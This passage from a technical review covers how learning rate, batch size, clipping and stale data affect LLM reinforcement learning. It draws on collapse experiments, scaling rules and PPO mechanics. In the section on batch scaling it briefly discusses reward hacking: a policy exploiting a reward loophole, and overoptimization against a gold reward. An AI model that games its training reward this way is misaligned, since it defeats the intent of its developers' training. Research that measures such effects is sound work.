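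| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 | Cumulative learning rate at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The step count at collapse varied tenfold, but the cumulative learning rate was the same every time. Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of mathematics problems with S = 16, collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates. Its cumulative learning rate at collapse was also the same each time, at a larger value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵.

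Whether a run collapses depends on S times the learning rate. On this grid, every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling S therefore halved the highest stable learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, however, S had no visible effect on the collapse time.

To test whether stable runs would eventually collapse, Song and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for about 1,400 updates at S = 32 with four slightly lower learning rates, and none collapsed. The run at 8 × 10⁻⁸ reached a cumulative learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 3.5 times the value at which the runs that collapsed had failed. So at S = 32, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ only postponed the collapse, but cutting it by another fifth apparently prevented it. A team that lowers the learning rate and sees improvement last longer can't tell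 from that alone whether it has prevented a collapse or only postponed it.

### Why some runs last longer

Song and colleagues explain both results with a feedback loop. Between refreshes, the current policy moves away from the one that generated its data. The stale data can then bias the gradient, and this bias grows with the gap between the two policies. If the bias points the way the policy has just been moving, it pushes the policy further in that direction. In their model, the loop sustains itself only when the learning rate times the average staleness exceeds a threshold, and this threshold sets the stability boundary.

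Above the threshold, the updates become so consistent that the policy moves at the maximum speed Adam's normalization allows, covering a fixed distance per unit of Λ. Training fails when the policy leaves the region where stale data are still useful. A larger S strengthens the feedback but can't increase this speed, so training collapses at the same Λ. Below the threshold, only random movement accumulates if the consistent movement stays bounded. The number of updates before failure then grows at least with the inverse square of the learning rate, so halving the rate allows at least four times as many updates instead of twice as many.

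This mechanism is plausible but unproven. Song and colleagues measure reward and gradient direction, and note that reward curves can't show whether the parameters are drifting or diffusing. The claim that stable runs diffuse is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that weights move in fairly straight lines across many ordinary setups. Perhaps healthy runs drift too, but in a harmless direction, in which case the two kinds of run would differ more in the direction their weights move than in the distance.

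The boundary matters when comparing runs, whatever its cause, because two of the 3-billion-parameter runs at S = 32 can have the same Λ and nearly the same learning rate when one has collapsed and the other is still improving. Λ works as a common scale among the collapsing runs, but 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ isn't a limit for the stable ones.

### How precise the rule is

The perfect agreement in the table is partly due to rounding. The team could date a collapse only to a refresh of the generating policy, so every recorded time is a multiple of S. At S = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the first refreshed copy had already collapsed, so the collapse could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. Song and colleagues calculate that, for a policy moving at constant speed, any budget above 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and up to 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ would produce the same Llama table. For Qwen3-8B, the range is 6.08 to 6.40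 × 10⁻⁵.

If each collapse happened in the interval before the refresh that revealed it, the run with the most precisely timed collapse at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ failed between updates 25 and 32, and the one at 10⁻⁷ failed between updates 289 and 320. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore made the run last 9 to 13 times as long. These times are rough, but they are precise enough to rule out random movement, which would have made it last about 100 times as long.

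Most settings had only one random seed. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32, where three seeds collapsed at the same refresh for every learning rate. This agreement is reassuring, but S = 32 gives the coarsest timing, so differences of up to 31 updates could go unnoticed. The doubled budget for Qwen3-8B is hard to interpret because the model family, size and training data all changed together.

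A second team, Li, Quan and colleagues, found a weaker dependence on the learning rate in *Two Clocks* (October 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without clipping, taking several optimizer steps on each set of responses. They counted a run as failed when its accuracy fell below half its best value or, if that never happened, when its gradients stayed abnormally large. Eighteen of 21 runs failed. For a fixed batch size, the time to failure was proportional to $\eta^{-\gamma}$, with a fitted $\gamma$ between 0.64 and 0.72. A $\gamma$ of 1 would mean failure at a fixed cumulative learning rate, and a $\gamma$ of 2 would mean random movement.

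Li and colleagues' statistical test did not reject the simple rule with γ = 1 (p ≈ 0.3), but it clearly rejected the random-movement rule. If the fitted values are exact, though, halving the learning rate makes a run last about 1.6 times as many steps, not twice as many. The slower run then fails at a cumulative learning rate about 20% lower, so Λ slightly understates the dose of low-learning-rate runs. Λ is still far more accurate than raw steps, which would be off by 60%.

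The constant also varies widely between setups. One of Li and colleagues' small-batch runs failed after 648 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a cumulative learning rate of about 6.5 × 10⁻³, which is about 200 times the Llama value. A team can measure a budget for its own setup but has no reason to expect another team's number to apply.

Collapse also differs from overoptimization in that the training reward itself falls. Song and colleagues' criterion would have classified an overoptimized run as stable. Their results support using Λ to line up collapse across learning rates, but finding out whether gold reward peaks at a fixed Λ would require measuring gold reward.

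### Learning rates that change during a run

Many runs raise the learning rate from zero during a short warm-up and then lower it, often along a cosine curve. Λ is then the area under the learning-rate curve. For example, a 400-step run that starts at 10⁻⁶ and follows a cosine down to zero has a cumulative learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the same as 200 steps at a constant 10⁻⁶. The first 200 steps contribute 82% of that total. If the gold reward levels off in the second half of such a run, this may be because the learning rate is too low to change the policy much.

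Researchers have tested this area most thoroughly in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, describe the loss at each step by

$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2.$$

Here $S_1$ is the area under the learning-rate curve, which they interpret as the approximate total movement of the parameters. $S_2$ corrects for lowering the learning rate, and its effect builds up over many steps after each reduction. They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. The formula then predicted the losses of 60,000-step runs with schedules it had not been fitted to, with an average error of about 0.2%.

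The correction for learning-rate decay is large. With Tissue and colleagues' fitted constants, 20,000 steps at a constant 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 40,000 steps along a cosine from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to zero have the same area under the learning-rate curve, but the predicted loss is 2.83 for the constant rate and 2.75 for the cosine. Reaching 2.75 at the constant rate would take about 52,000 steps, or 2.6 times the area. Tissue and colleagues compare the loss surface to a slide that the model moves down while bouncing between the side walls. A lower learning rate reduces the bouncing, so two models can be equally far down the slide and still have different losses.

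*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea. When learning rates are small, gradient descent approximates a continuous flow in which each step lasts for a time equal to its learning rate. Two runs with equal areas under their learning rate curves have followed the flow for the same time, so their losses should be similar. Luo and colleagues found that the losses were similar but still differed by too much to ignore, so they added a more detailed correction for each reduction in the learning rate. The resulting law was accurate enough to design a schedule that outperformed the standard cosine schedule on a 400-million-parameter model.

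Faraj (2025), in *Tuning Learning Rates with the Cumulative-Learning Constant*, proposes that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the total amount of training data, so that their product is a constant for each architecture. The evidence comes from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Faraj used the best constant rate to predict the best starting value for a rate that halves after each pass through the data. With 13 passes, the prediction of 0.00275 matched the best of nine values tried, but with 5 passes, the prediction was 0.00284 and the best value was 0.004. The proportionality is also rough. When the number of passes doubled, the best constant rate should have halved, but in the published tables it fell to between 31% and 71% of its previous value. Even if the constant were exact, it would only predict which learning rate gives the lowest loss. It wouldn't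 show that two runs whose learning rates add up to the same total have undergone the same optimization pressure.

Reinforcement learning researchers have so far used the learning-rate sum but not the corrections to it. Song and colleagues' theory allows the learning rate to vary as long as the policy keeps drifting steadily, but all their runs used constant rates. Li and colleagues also held the rate constant after a short warm-up. The pretraining formulas can't be reused directly because they predict loss on a fixed supply of text. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data, and the quantities of interest are reward and KL. By analogy with pretraining, lowering the learning rate might leave a policy with less random movement, and so a smaller KL, than a constant-rate run with the same Λ.

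The available evidence on learning rate schedules in reinforcement learning is about avoiding collapse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that the reward in a Qwen3-8B run with a constant learning rate peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. A cosine schedule with warm-up avoided the failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failed runs, also lists a constant learning rate as a cause of sudden collapse after 80 to 200 steps when the policy's outputs are also becoming less varied. It recommends cosine decay.

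Learning rate decay might work because smaller steps are safer late in training, when gradient estimates are less reliable, as *Structure Over Scale* argues. But the schedule in that paper warms up over the first tenth of training and ends at 15% of the peak rate, so its cumulative learning rate is only about 57% of that of a constant schedule of the same length. The run with decay may have ended before reaching the cumulative learning rate at which the constant-rate run failed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to keep training at the reduced rate until the cumulative learning rates matched.

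## Adjusting step counts for the batch size

With four times the batch size, each optimizer step has a more accurate gradient but uses four times as many episodes. Most teams also raise the learning rate, so the small-batch and large-batch runs differ in step count, learning rate and gradient noise. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing the runs at equal numbers of episodes. This works over a fairly wide range of batch sizes, provided the learning rate changes by the right factor.

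### Two small steps and one large step

In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update is the learning rate times the average gradient over the batch. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, compare two such steps with a single step on the same data. Write $g_A(\theta)$ for the average gradient over batch A when the parameters are θ. Two steps, on equally large batches A and B, give

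$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_A(\theta_0) - \eta\, g_B(\theta_1).$$

If we merge the batches and double the learning rate, one step gives

$$\theta_2' = \theta_0 - 2\eta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g_A(\theta_0) + g_B(\theta_0)\right] = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_A(\theta_0) - \eta\, g_B(\theta_0).$$

The only difference is that the two-step run computes the second gradient at $\theta_1$, while the one-step run computes it at $\theta_0$. With small batches, a single step is mostly noise and hardly changes the gradient, so the results are nearly the same.

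The approximation is worse where the loss has high curvature. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate η and no noise starts at θ = 1 on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$. If ηh = 0.1, two steps reach 0.81 and one double-sized step reaches 0.80. If ηh = 0.8, two steps reach 0.04, but one double-sized step overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.6.

This is the reasoning behind the *linear scaling rule* for SGD, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. A run with four times the batch size takes a quarter of the steps at four times the learning rate, so its cumulative learning rate Λ doesn't change. Under SGD, Λ could therefore account for changes in batch size as well as learning rate.

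### Why Adam needs a square root

Adam complicates this because the typical gradient size it divides by depends on the batch size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) works through a simple case. Suppose the gradient for one parameter has mean $\bar g$ and noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over B episodes makes σ proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. If the noise is much larger than the mean, Adam divides by roughly σ. After k steps with learning rate η, the parameter has moved by $k\eta\bar g/\sigma$ on average, with variance $k\eta^2$.

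If the batch size grows by a factor of κ and the number of episodes stays the same, the step count k falls by a factor of κ and the noise σ falls by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. Multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$ then keeps both the average movement and the random spread the same, which is the *square-root scaling rule*. For example, with four times the batch size, Adam divides by half as much noise, which doubles the consistent part of each update. Doubling the learning rate doubles it again, which makes up for taking a quarter of the steps.

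The full rule also adjusts Adam's running averages so that they cover the same number of episodes. When the batch size increases fourfold, the setting for the average squared gradient falls from 0.999 to 0.996. Many teams skip this adjustment, and Hilton and colleagues found that it made little difference. In Malladi and colleagues' tests on a small image-classification dataset, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 under the full rule changed accuracy by at most 3%. In Hilton and colleagues' video-game experiments, the square-root rule clearly beat the linear rule for Adam.

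The derivation of the square-root rule requires noisy gradients. In the approximation from the previous section, a gradient whose mean is ρ times its standard deviation gives an average update of $\rho/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ times the learning rate. Quadrupling the batch size doubles ρ. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the average update, as the rule assumes, but going from 3 to 6 increases it by only 4%, because almost all of each update was already consistent. In the second case, a quarter of the steps at twice the learning rate moves the parameter only about half as far, so the linear rule would work better.

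### A fourfold increase in a real run

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent trained the same model on mathematics problems with several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate by the square-root rule. Two of their runs reached the target accuracy of 77% after the same number of episodes.

| | Smaller batch | Larger batch | Ratio |
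|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per step | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| Steps | 120 | 30 | 1/4 |
| Episodes | 122,880 | 122,880 | 1 |
| Cumulative learning rate | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/2 |
| Steps × learning rate squared | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

The smaller-batch run received four times as much optimization as the larger-batch run when measured by step count, and twice as much when measured by cumulative learning rate. The two runs received equal amounts when measured by episodes, or by the number of steps multiplied by the squared learning rate, which is consistent with their similar accuracy.

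No single correction based only on steps and learning rates works both when the batch size is fixed and when it changes. Steps times squared learning rate is the better dose when the batch size changes, but the collapse experiments in the previous section ruled it out for runs with a fixed batch size. Λ did much better in those experiments but is off by a factor of two here.

The right correction for batch size depends on how noisy the updates are and whether they add up in a consistent direction. When gradients are noisy, Adam's updates have about the same length at any batch size, so if they mostly cancel out, the movement depends only on the squared learning rates. If the noisy updates consistently favor one direction, the part that accumulates grows with the square root of the batch size b. When updates are nearly noise-free, that part is already about as large as it can be, so a larger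 batch doesn't increase it.

| Updates | Quantity to match | Larger-batch run relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy and mostly canceling | sum of η² | equal |
| Noisy but aligned over many steps | √b × sum of η | equal |
| Nearly noise-free and aligned | sum of η | half |

At a fixed batch size, √b is a constant, so both kinds of aligned movement reduce to Λ.

The *Two Clocks* experiments by Li and colleagues, a different group from the Tencent team, support the √b correction for collapse. Their unclipped runs also varied the batch size 32-fold. A statistical test rejected a law that predicted the time of failure using the learning rate but not the batch size (p < 0.0001), and did not reject the law that included √b.

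Three runs show the size of the correction. The small-batch run that lasted 648 steps used 64 episodes per step, while two runs with 512 episodes per step and a learning rate 2.8 times as high failed after 56 and 80 steps. If we ignore the short warm-up, the large-batch runs had cumulative learning rates of 1.6 × 10⁻³ and 2.3 × 10⁻³ at failure, roughly a quarter and a third of the small-batch run's. Multiplying by √b gives 0.052 for the small-batch run and 0.036 and 0.051 for the large-batch runs. The three runs failed after about 41,000, 29,000 and 41,000 episodes, respectively.

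### The critical batch size

Larger batches eventually stop saving steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1.$$

S is the number of steps a run needs to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of training examples, or episodes in our case. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps that could ever suffice, using enormous batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest episodes, using tiny ones. The *critical batch size* is $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. Since E is the batch size B times S, the formula rearranges to

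$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

Suppose a task needs at least 100 steps and at least 100,000 episodes, so the critical batch size is 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps to target | Episodes to target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 250 | 500 | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 4,000 | 125 | 500,000 |
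| 10,000 | 110 | 1,100,000 |

Between batch sizes of 100 and 250, the number of episodes needed differs by only 14%, while the number of steps differs by more than a factor of two. Between 4,000 and 10,000, the reverse is true. Episodes are therefore the natural unit for comparing runs well below the critical batch size and steps for runs well above it, but neither works well near it.

McCandlish and colleagues found this formula fitted most of their tasks well, including image recognition, language modeling and games. The critical batch size ranged from tens of examples for a simple image model to millions of game frames for Dota 2, a complex team strategy game. They could predict the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten from the *gradient noise scale*, which is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

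The critical size also changes during training. As a model improves, the average gradient usually shrinks faster than the noise, so larger batches become useful. In one-on-one Dota, the critical size rose from about 50,000 frames early in training to 3 million. A fixed batch can therefore start above the critical size and finish below it. When that happens, no single conversion rate between steps and episodes holds for the whole run.

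These figures also assume that someone tunes the learning rate separately for each batch size. When the square-root rule sets it instead, the useful limit depends on the learning rate. *Two Clocks* estimates that its limit fell from about 9,300 to 1,900 episodes, counted over eight optimizer steps, when the base learning rate was raised tenfold. Both values were far lower than the gradient noise scale would suggest. Li and colleagues attribute this to longer steps losing more progress to curvature, though they didn't measure the curvature directly.

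### The Tencent sweep

In August 2026, the Tencent team reported the most extensive test of these ideas in language-model reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, using GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems. Each step used between 64 and 4,096 prompts, with 8 responses per prompt, and made one parameter update. The team scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule from a base of 10⁻⁶ at 128 prompts and did not change the other optimizer settings. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, averaging over 32 responses per problem.

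When plotted against episodes, the curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts stayed roughly within one percentage point of their average. The curves for 2,048 and 4,096 prompts diverged from the rest. The table shows how much training each batch size needed to reach 77%.

| Prompts per step | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | Steps to target | Episodes to target | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
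| 128 | 1.00 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2.00 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.00 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 1.00 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

As the batch grew from 128 to 1,024 prompts, the step count fell eightfold while the episode count stayed the same. The episode counts match exactly partly because of checkpoint spacing, and the 256-prompt run was slightly short of the target, at 76.7%. The 60% penalty for the two largest batches is also imprecise, since one step of the largest run uses 32,768 episodes. Still, between 128 and 1,024 prompts, step counts would have been wrong by a factor of eight, while episode counts were close to right.

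The time to reach the target fell by 29% when the batch size increased from 128 to 1,024 prompts on the same hardware, because GPUs generate responses more efficiently in larger groups. The runs used the same number of episodes, so GPU-hours would have understated the optimization in the large-batch run relative to the small-batch run.

In the last row of the table, the Tencent team doubled the batch but kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. That run needed 67% more episodes than the 128-prompt run, though the true increase could be as low as 50% because of checkpoint spacing. Since the learning rate stayed the same, the result helps distinguish between the corrections based on √b times Λ and on the sum of squared learning rates. If runs reached the target at equal steps, equal Λ or an equal sum of squared learning rates, doubling the batch would double the episodes needed. If they reached it at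 equal √b times Λ, it would add 41%. If only episodes mattered, it would add nothing. The √b correction comes closest, though it underestimates the increase.

The team also tested whether batch size should be counted in prompts or responses. A run with 128 prompts and 8 responses per prompt learned at about the same rate per episode as one with 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The same was true of 256 prompts with 8 responses and 128 prompts with 16. For this recipe, the effective batch size is therefore the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt, after filtering out prompts with uniform rewards. The team tried only 8 and 16 responses per prompt, and the runs were equivalent in terms of accuracy. Deng and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that the number of responses can also affect when hacking begins.

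A second set of experiments used PPO on a Tencent model with 3 billion active parameters. Batches of 256 to 2,048 episodes gave similar curves, but 4,096 did not. The limit was much lower than in the GRPO runs, where 8,192 episodes per step still worked, so a team can't assume that a limit found in one setup holds in another. PPO also has two batch sizes that can change separately, one for collecting episodes and one for updating on them.

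The *Two Clocks* results are less favorable to large batches, even with one update per batch. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 episodes per step raised the number of episodes needed to reach 15% accuracy by 20 to 45%. The Tencent team saw no clear penalty over the same range, but they used a much larger model and a target later in training. With eight updates per set of responses, the penalty in *Two Clocks* rose from 40% at the lowest learning rate to 134% at the highest. However, the unclipped runs collapsed after similar numbers of episodes with small and large batches. After the same number of episodes, a large-batch policy may therefore have learned less but be just as close to collapse, so how to convert step counts between batch sizes depends on which outcome one is trying to match.

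### Checking a new setup

Two checks can show whether episodes are a fair unit for a particular set of runs. One uses gradient norms, which most training programs already log. For a batch of size B, the expected squared norm is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|g_B|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B},$$

where G is the true average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of single-episode gradients. When noise dominates, the norm falls with the square root of the batch size, so a plot of log norm against log batch size has a slope of −0.5. When the true gradient dominates, the slope approaches zero. In the Tencent GRPO runs, the slope was −0.468 from 64 to 1,024 prompts. Doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 multiplied the norm by 0.823 instead of the 0.707 that pure noise would give.

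Putting 0.823 into the formula gives a gradient noise scale of roughly 30,000 episodes, which predicts a slope of about −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the measured value. The same calculation fails for the PPO runs. Their final doubling multiplied the norm by 0.905, which implies a noise scale of about 1,200 episodes. A scale that small would give a slope near −0.3 over the smaller batches, but the measured slope was −0.471. The norms come from different policies trained at different learning rates, so the flattening is a warning sign and not a precise measurement.

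The other check is to overlay the learning curves. A team chooses a reference batch size, scales the learning rate for the others, and plots held-out performance against episodes. It should set a tolerance in advance and repeat at least one run with a new random seed to see how much curves differ by chance. Agreement at one target is weak evidence, because two curves can cross there and differ elsewhere. Curves that separate don't prove that the batch has passed the critical size, because a different learning rate may bring them back together.

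Even a close match gives little information about overoptimization. The Tencent team define batch-size invariance by expected task performance and state that runs can meet this definition while learning different policies. They measured held-out accuracy but did not report KL or how far the training reward diverged from a gold reward. Batch size can also change where training ends up, as in Khatri and colleagues' large-batch run, which had a higher fitted ceiling.

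In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested hundreds of scaling rules and found no single rule that was best for both language-model pretraining and image classification. They used Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights. In a simplified model, the best scaling shifted from square-root to linear for directions with high curvature and little noise. They then raised the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining, using square-root scaling. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 directions with the highest curvature, out of about 85 million, removed 35% to 59.5% of the resulting loss penalty during most of the run. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the penalty by at most 3%.

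If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, square-root scaling makes a larger-batch run apply the same optimization pressure as a smaller-batch run in directions where the gradient is noisy, and less where it is clean. In the fourfold example, a parameter with a nearly noise-free gradient would move about half as far. A loophole that earns reward almost every time the policy uses it might produce an unusually clean gradient, so the larger-batch run could exploit it less while matching the smaller-batch run's accuracy. This is speculative, and other effects of batch size could work in the opposite direction. Testing it would require gold scores for checkpoints from both runs at several equal episode counts.

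## Accounting for clipping, KL penalties, data reuse and stale episodes

Correcting for learning rate and batch size is enough only if nothing else changes how far an optimizer step moves the policy. But most recipes also limit how far the policy can move, and many train on the same episodes more than once or on episodes from an older policy. So two runs with the same number of steps, learning rate and batch size can still move their policies by different amounts.

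### The clipped objective

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO usually takes several optimizer steps on each batch before collecting a new one. After the first step, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, measure the difference for each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, $r = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$. A ratio of 1.3 means that the token is now 30% more probable. PPO then maximizes the average over all tokens of

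$$L = \min\left(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right).$$

A is the *advantage*, which is positive if the token led to a better reward than expected and negative if it led to a worse one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range, where ε is commonly 0.2.

Suppose a token's ratio is 1.3 and ε is 0.2. If the advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and PPO uses the smaller, 1.2. This is a constant, so the token's gradient is zero and does not raise its probability further. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, so PPO uses −1.3. That value still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back down.

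| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | PPO uses | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

A token's gradient is zero only when the token has moved past the limit in the rewarded direction. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this as a rule that keeps a token's gradient if $A(r-1) \le 0$ or $|r-1| \le \epsilon$, and notes that GRPO uses the same rule.

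Clipping matters a great deal when a run takes many steps per batch. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 but −0.39 without clipping, mainly because of a very low score on one task. On the first step of a fresh batch, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. A run that takes one step per batch, on responses from the current policy, should therefore clip almost no tokens.

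### What clipping does to a step

If PPO clips 30% of the tokens in a batch, those tokens contribute nothing to the gradient but still count in the average. They would have pushed the policy further in the direction it was already moving, so a heavily clipped step usually moves the policy less than an unclipped one.

Adam partly hides this effect when the clipped fraction is steady. But clipping tends to build up over the steps on one batch and reset when the next batch arrives, usually too quickly for Adam to adapt. The last steps on a batch are therefore likely to be smaller than the first.

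Clipping also doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves. It removes a clipped token's own gradient but does nothing to pull the token's ratio back. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that gradients from other samples can still push the ratio further out, because all samples share the same parameters, and so can the optimizer's momentum. In over a million samples from standard benchmark tasks, the conditions for this drift held 25–45% of the time, depending on the task. The nominal upper limit on the ratio was 1.2, but the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task.

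A ratio inside the limits doesn't guarantee a small change either, because it covers only the sampled token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and training changes them to 0.50, 0.50 and 0. If the policy sampled the first token, the ratio is exactly 1. Yet the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.35 nats, and that of the old policy from the new one is infinite.

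This problem is worse in language models because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far past the limit, while the common token's is 0.81, just inside it. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the first change adds about 0.04 nats of KL and the second about 0.43. PPO would therefore clip the first change but allow the second, even though the second adds about 12 times as much KL.

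The clipped fraction is therefore a poor measure of distance. It also depends on the software, because the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that this makes the probability ratios for rare tokens highly volatile, so some clipping can occur on the first step. They replaced the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability had moved across the vocabulary, and training became more stable and efficient.

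Changing the clip limit can also change a run's performance ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues raised the upper limit in DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower limits, the fitted ceiling rose and then fell. With CISPO, a loss that caps the ratio's weight but keeps every token's gradient, upper limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results. Rescaling the step counts of two DAPO runs with different clip limits therefore won't necessarily make their curves match.

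### The two roles of the old policy

The old policy serves two purposes in PPO, and Hilton and colleagues showed that a different policy can be used for each. The first purpose is to correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the data. If the policy that generated the data gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.1, the token appears in the batch twice as often as it would under the current policy, so its contribution needs a weight of 0.5. This correction requires the policy that generated the data, called the *behavior policy*.

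The second job is to limit how fast the policy changes, by holding it near an earlier version of itself. Hilton and colleagues call this version the *proximal policy*, and argue that any recent policy will do. Their decoupled objective is

$$L = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\left(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

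Clipping now depends only on how far the policy has moved from the proximal policy, and the fraction in front helps correct for the data having been collected by a different policy. If the proximal policy is the one that collected the data, the fraction is 1 and the formula is ordinary PPO.

The age of the proximal policy determines how fast the current policy can move. If clipping really did keep every ratio below 1.2, a token's probability could rise by 20% per batch with a proximal policy that is always one batch old, and roughly double over four batches, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. With a proximal policy that is always four batches old, it could rise by only 20% over the same period, even though the logs of both runs would show the same steps, learning rate and clip limit.

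The same reasoning applies to a KL penalty toward the proximal policy. Hilton and colleagues compare the penalty to a rubber band, which pulls equally hard if it is attached half as far away and made twice as thick. In a grid search on one video game, halving the proximal policy's age and doubling the penalty largely cancelled out. After several rounds of halving and doubling, performance gradually declined, which they attribute to noise in very recent proximal policies.

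### The Procgen experiments

Hilton and colleagues tested the separation on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They stored each batch for a fixed number of iterations before training on it, where an iteration is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. They compared three versions of PPO:

- Using a recent policy for both jobs corrected for the wrong data source, and training became highly unstable with even a little staleness.
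- Using the behavior policy for both jobs gave the right correction but tied the current policy to an increasingly old one. This slowed learning unnecessarily when the data were slightly stale, though the extra stability helped when they were very stale.
- Using the behavior policy for the correction and a recent policy for the limit caused little loss of performance until the data were about 8 iterations old.

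At the default settings, each iteration covered 65,536 game steps and 24 optimizer updates, so 8 iterations come to about 190 updates. This tolerance for staleness may not carry over to language models, where Song and colleagues found that the highest stable learning rate fell as staleness increased. Khatri and colleagues capped the lag at a few steps and found that limits of 4 and 8 performed equally well.

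A second Procgen experiment tested whether runs with very different batch sizes could match at equal amounts of data. With a smaller batch, ordinary PPO replaces the proximal policy after fewer episodes, so the policy can move faster per episode. To prevent this, Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of past weights as the proximal policy and kept its average age, measured in game steps, constant. They also scaled Adam's learning rate and adjusted advantage normalization. They used PPG (phasic policy gradient), a relative of PPO that by default makes one policy pass over each batch.

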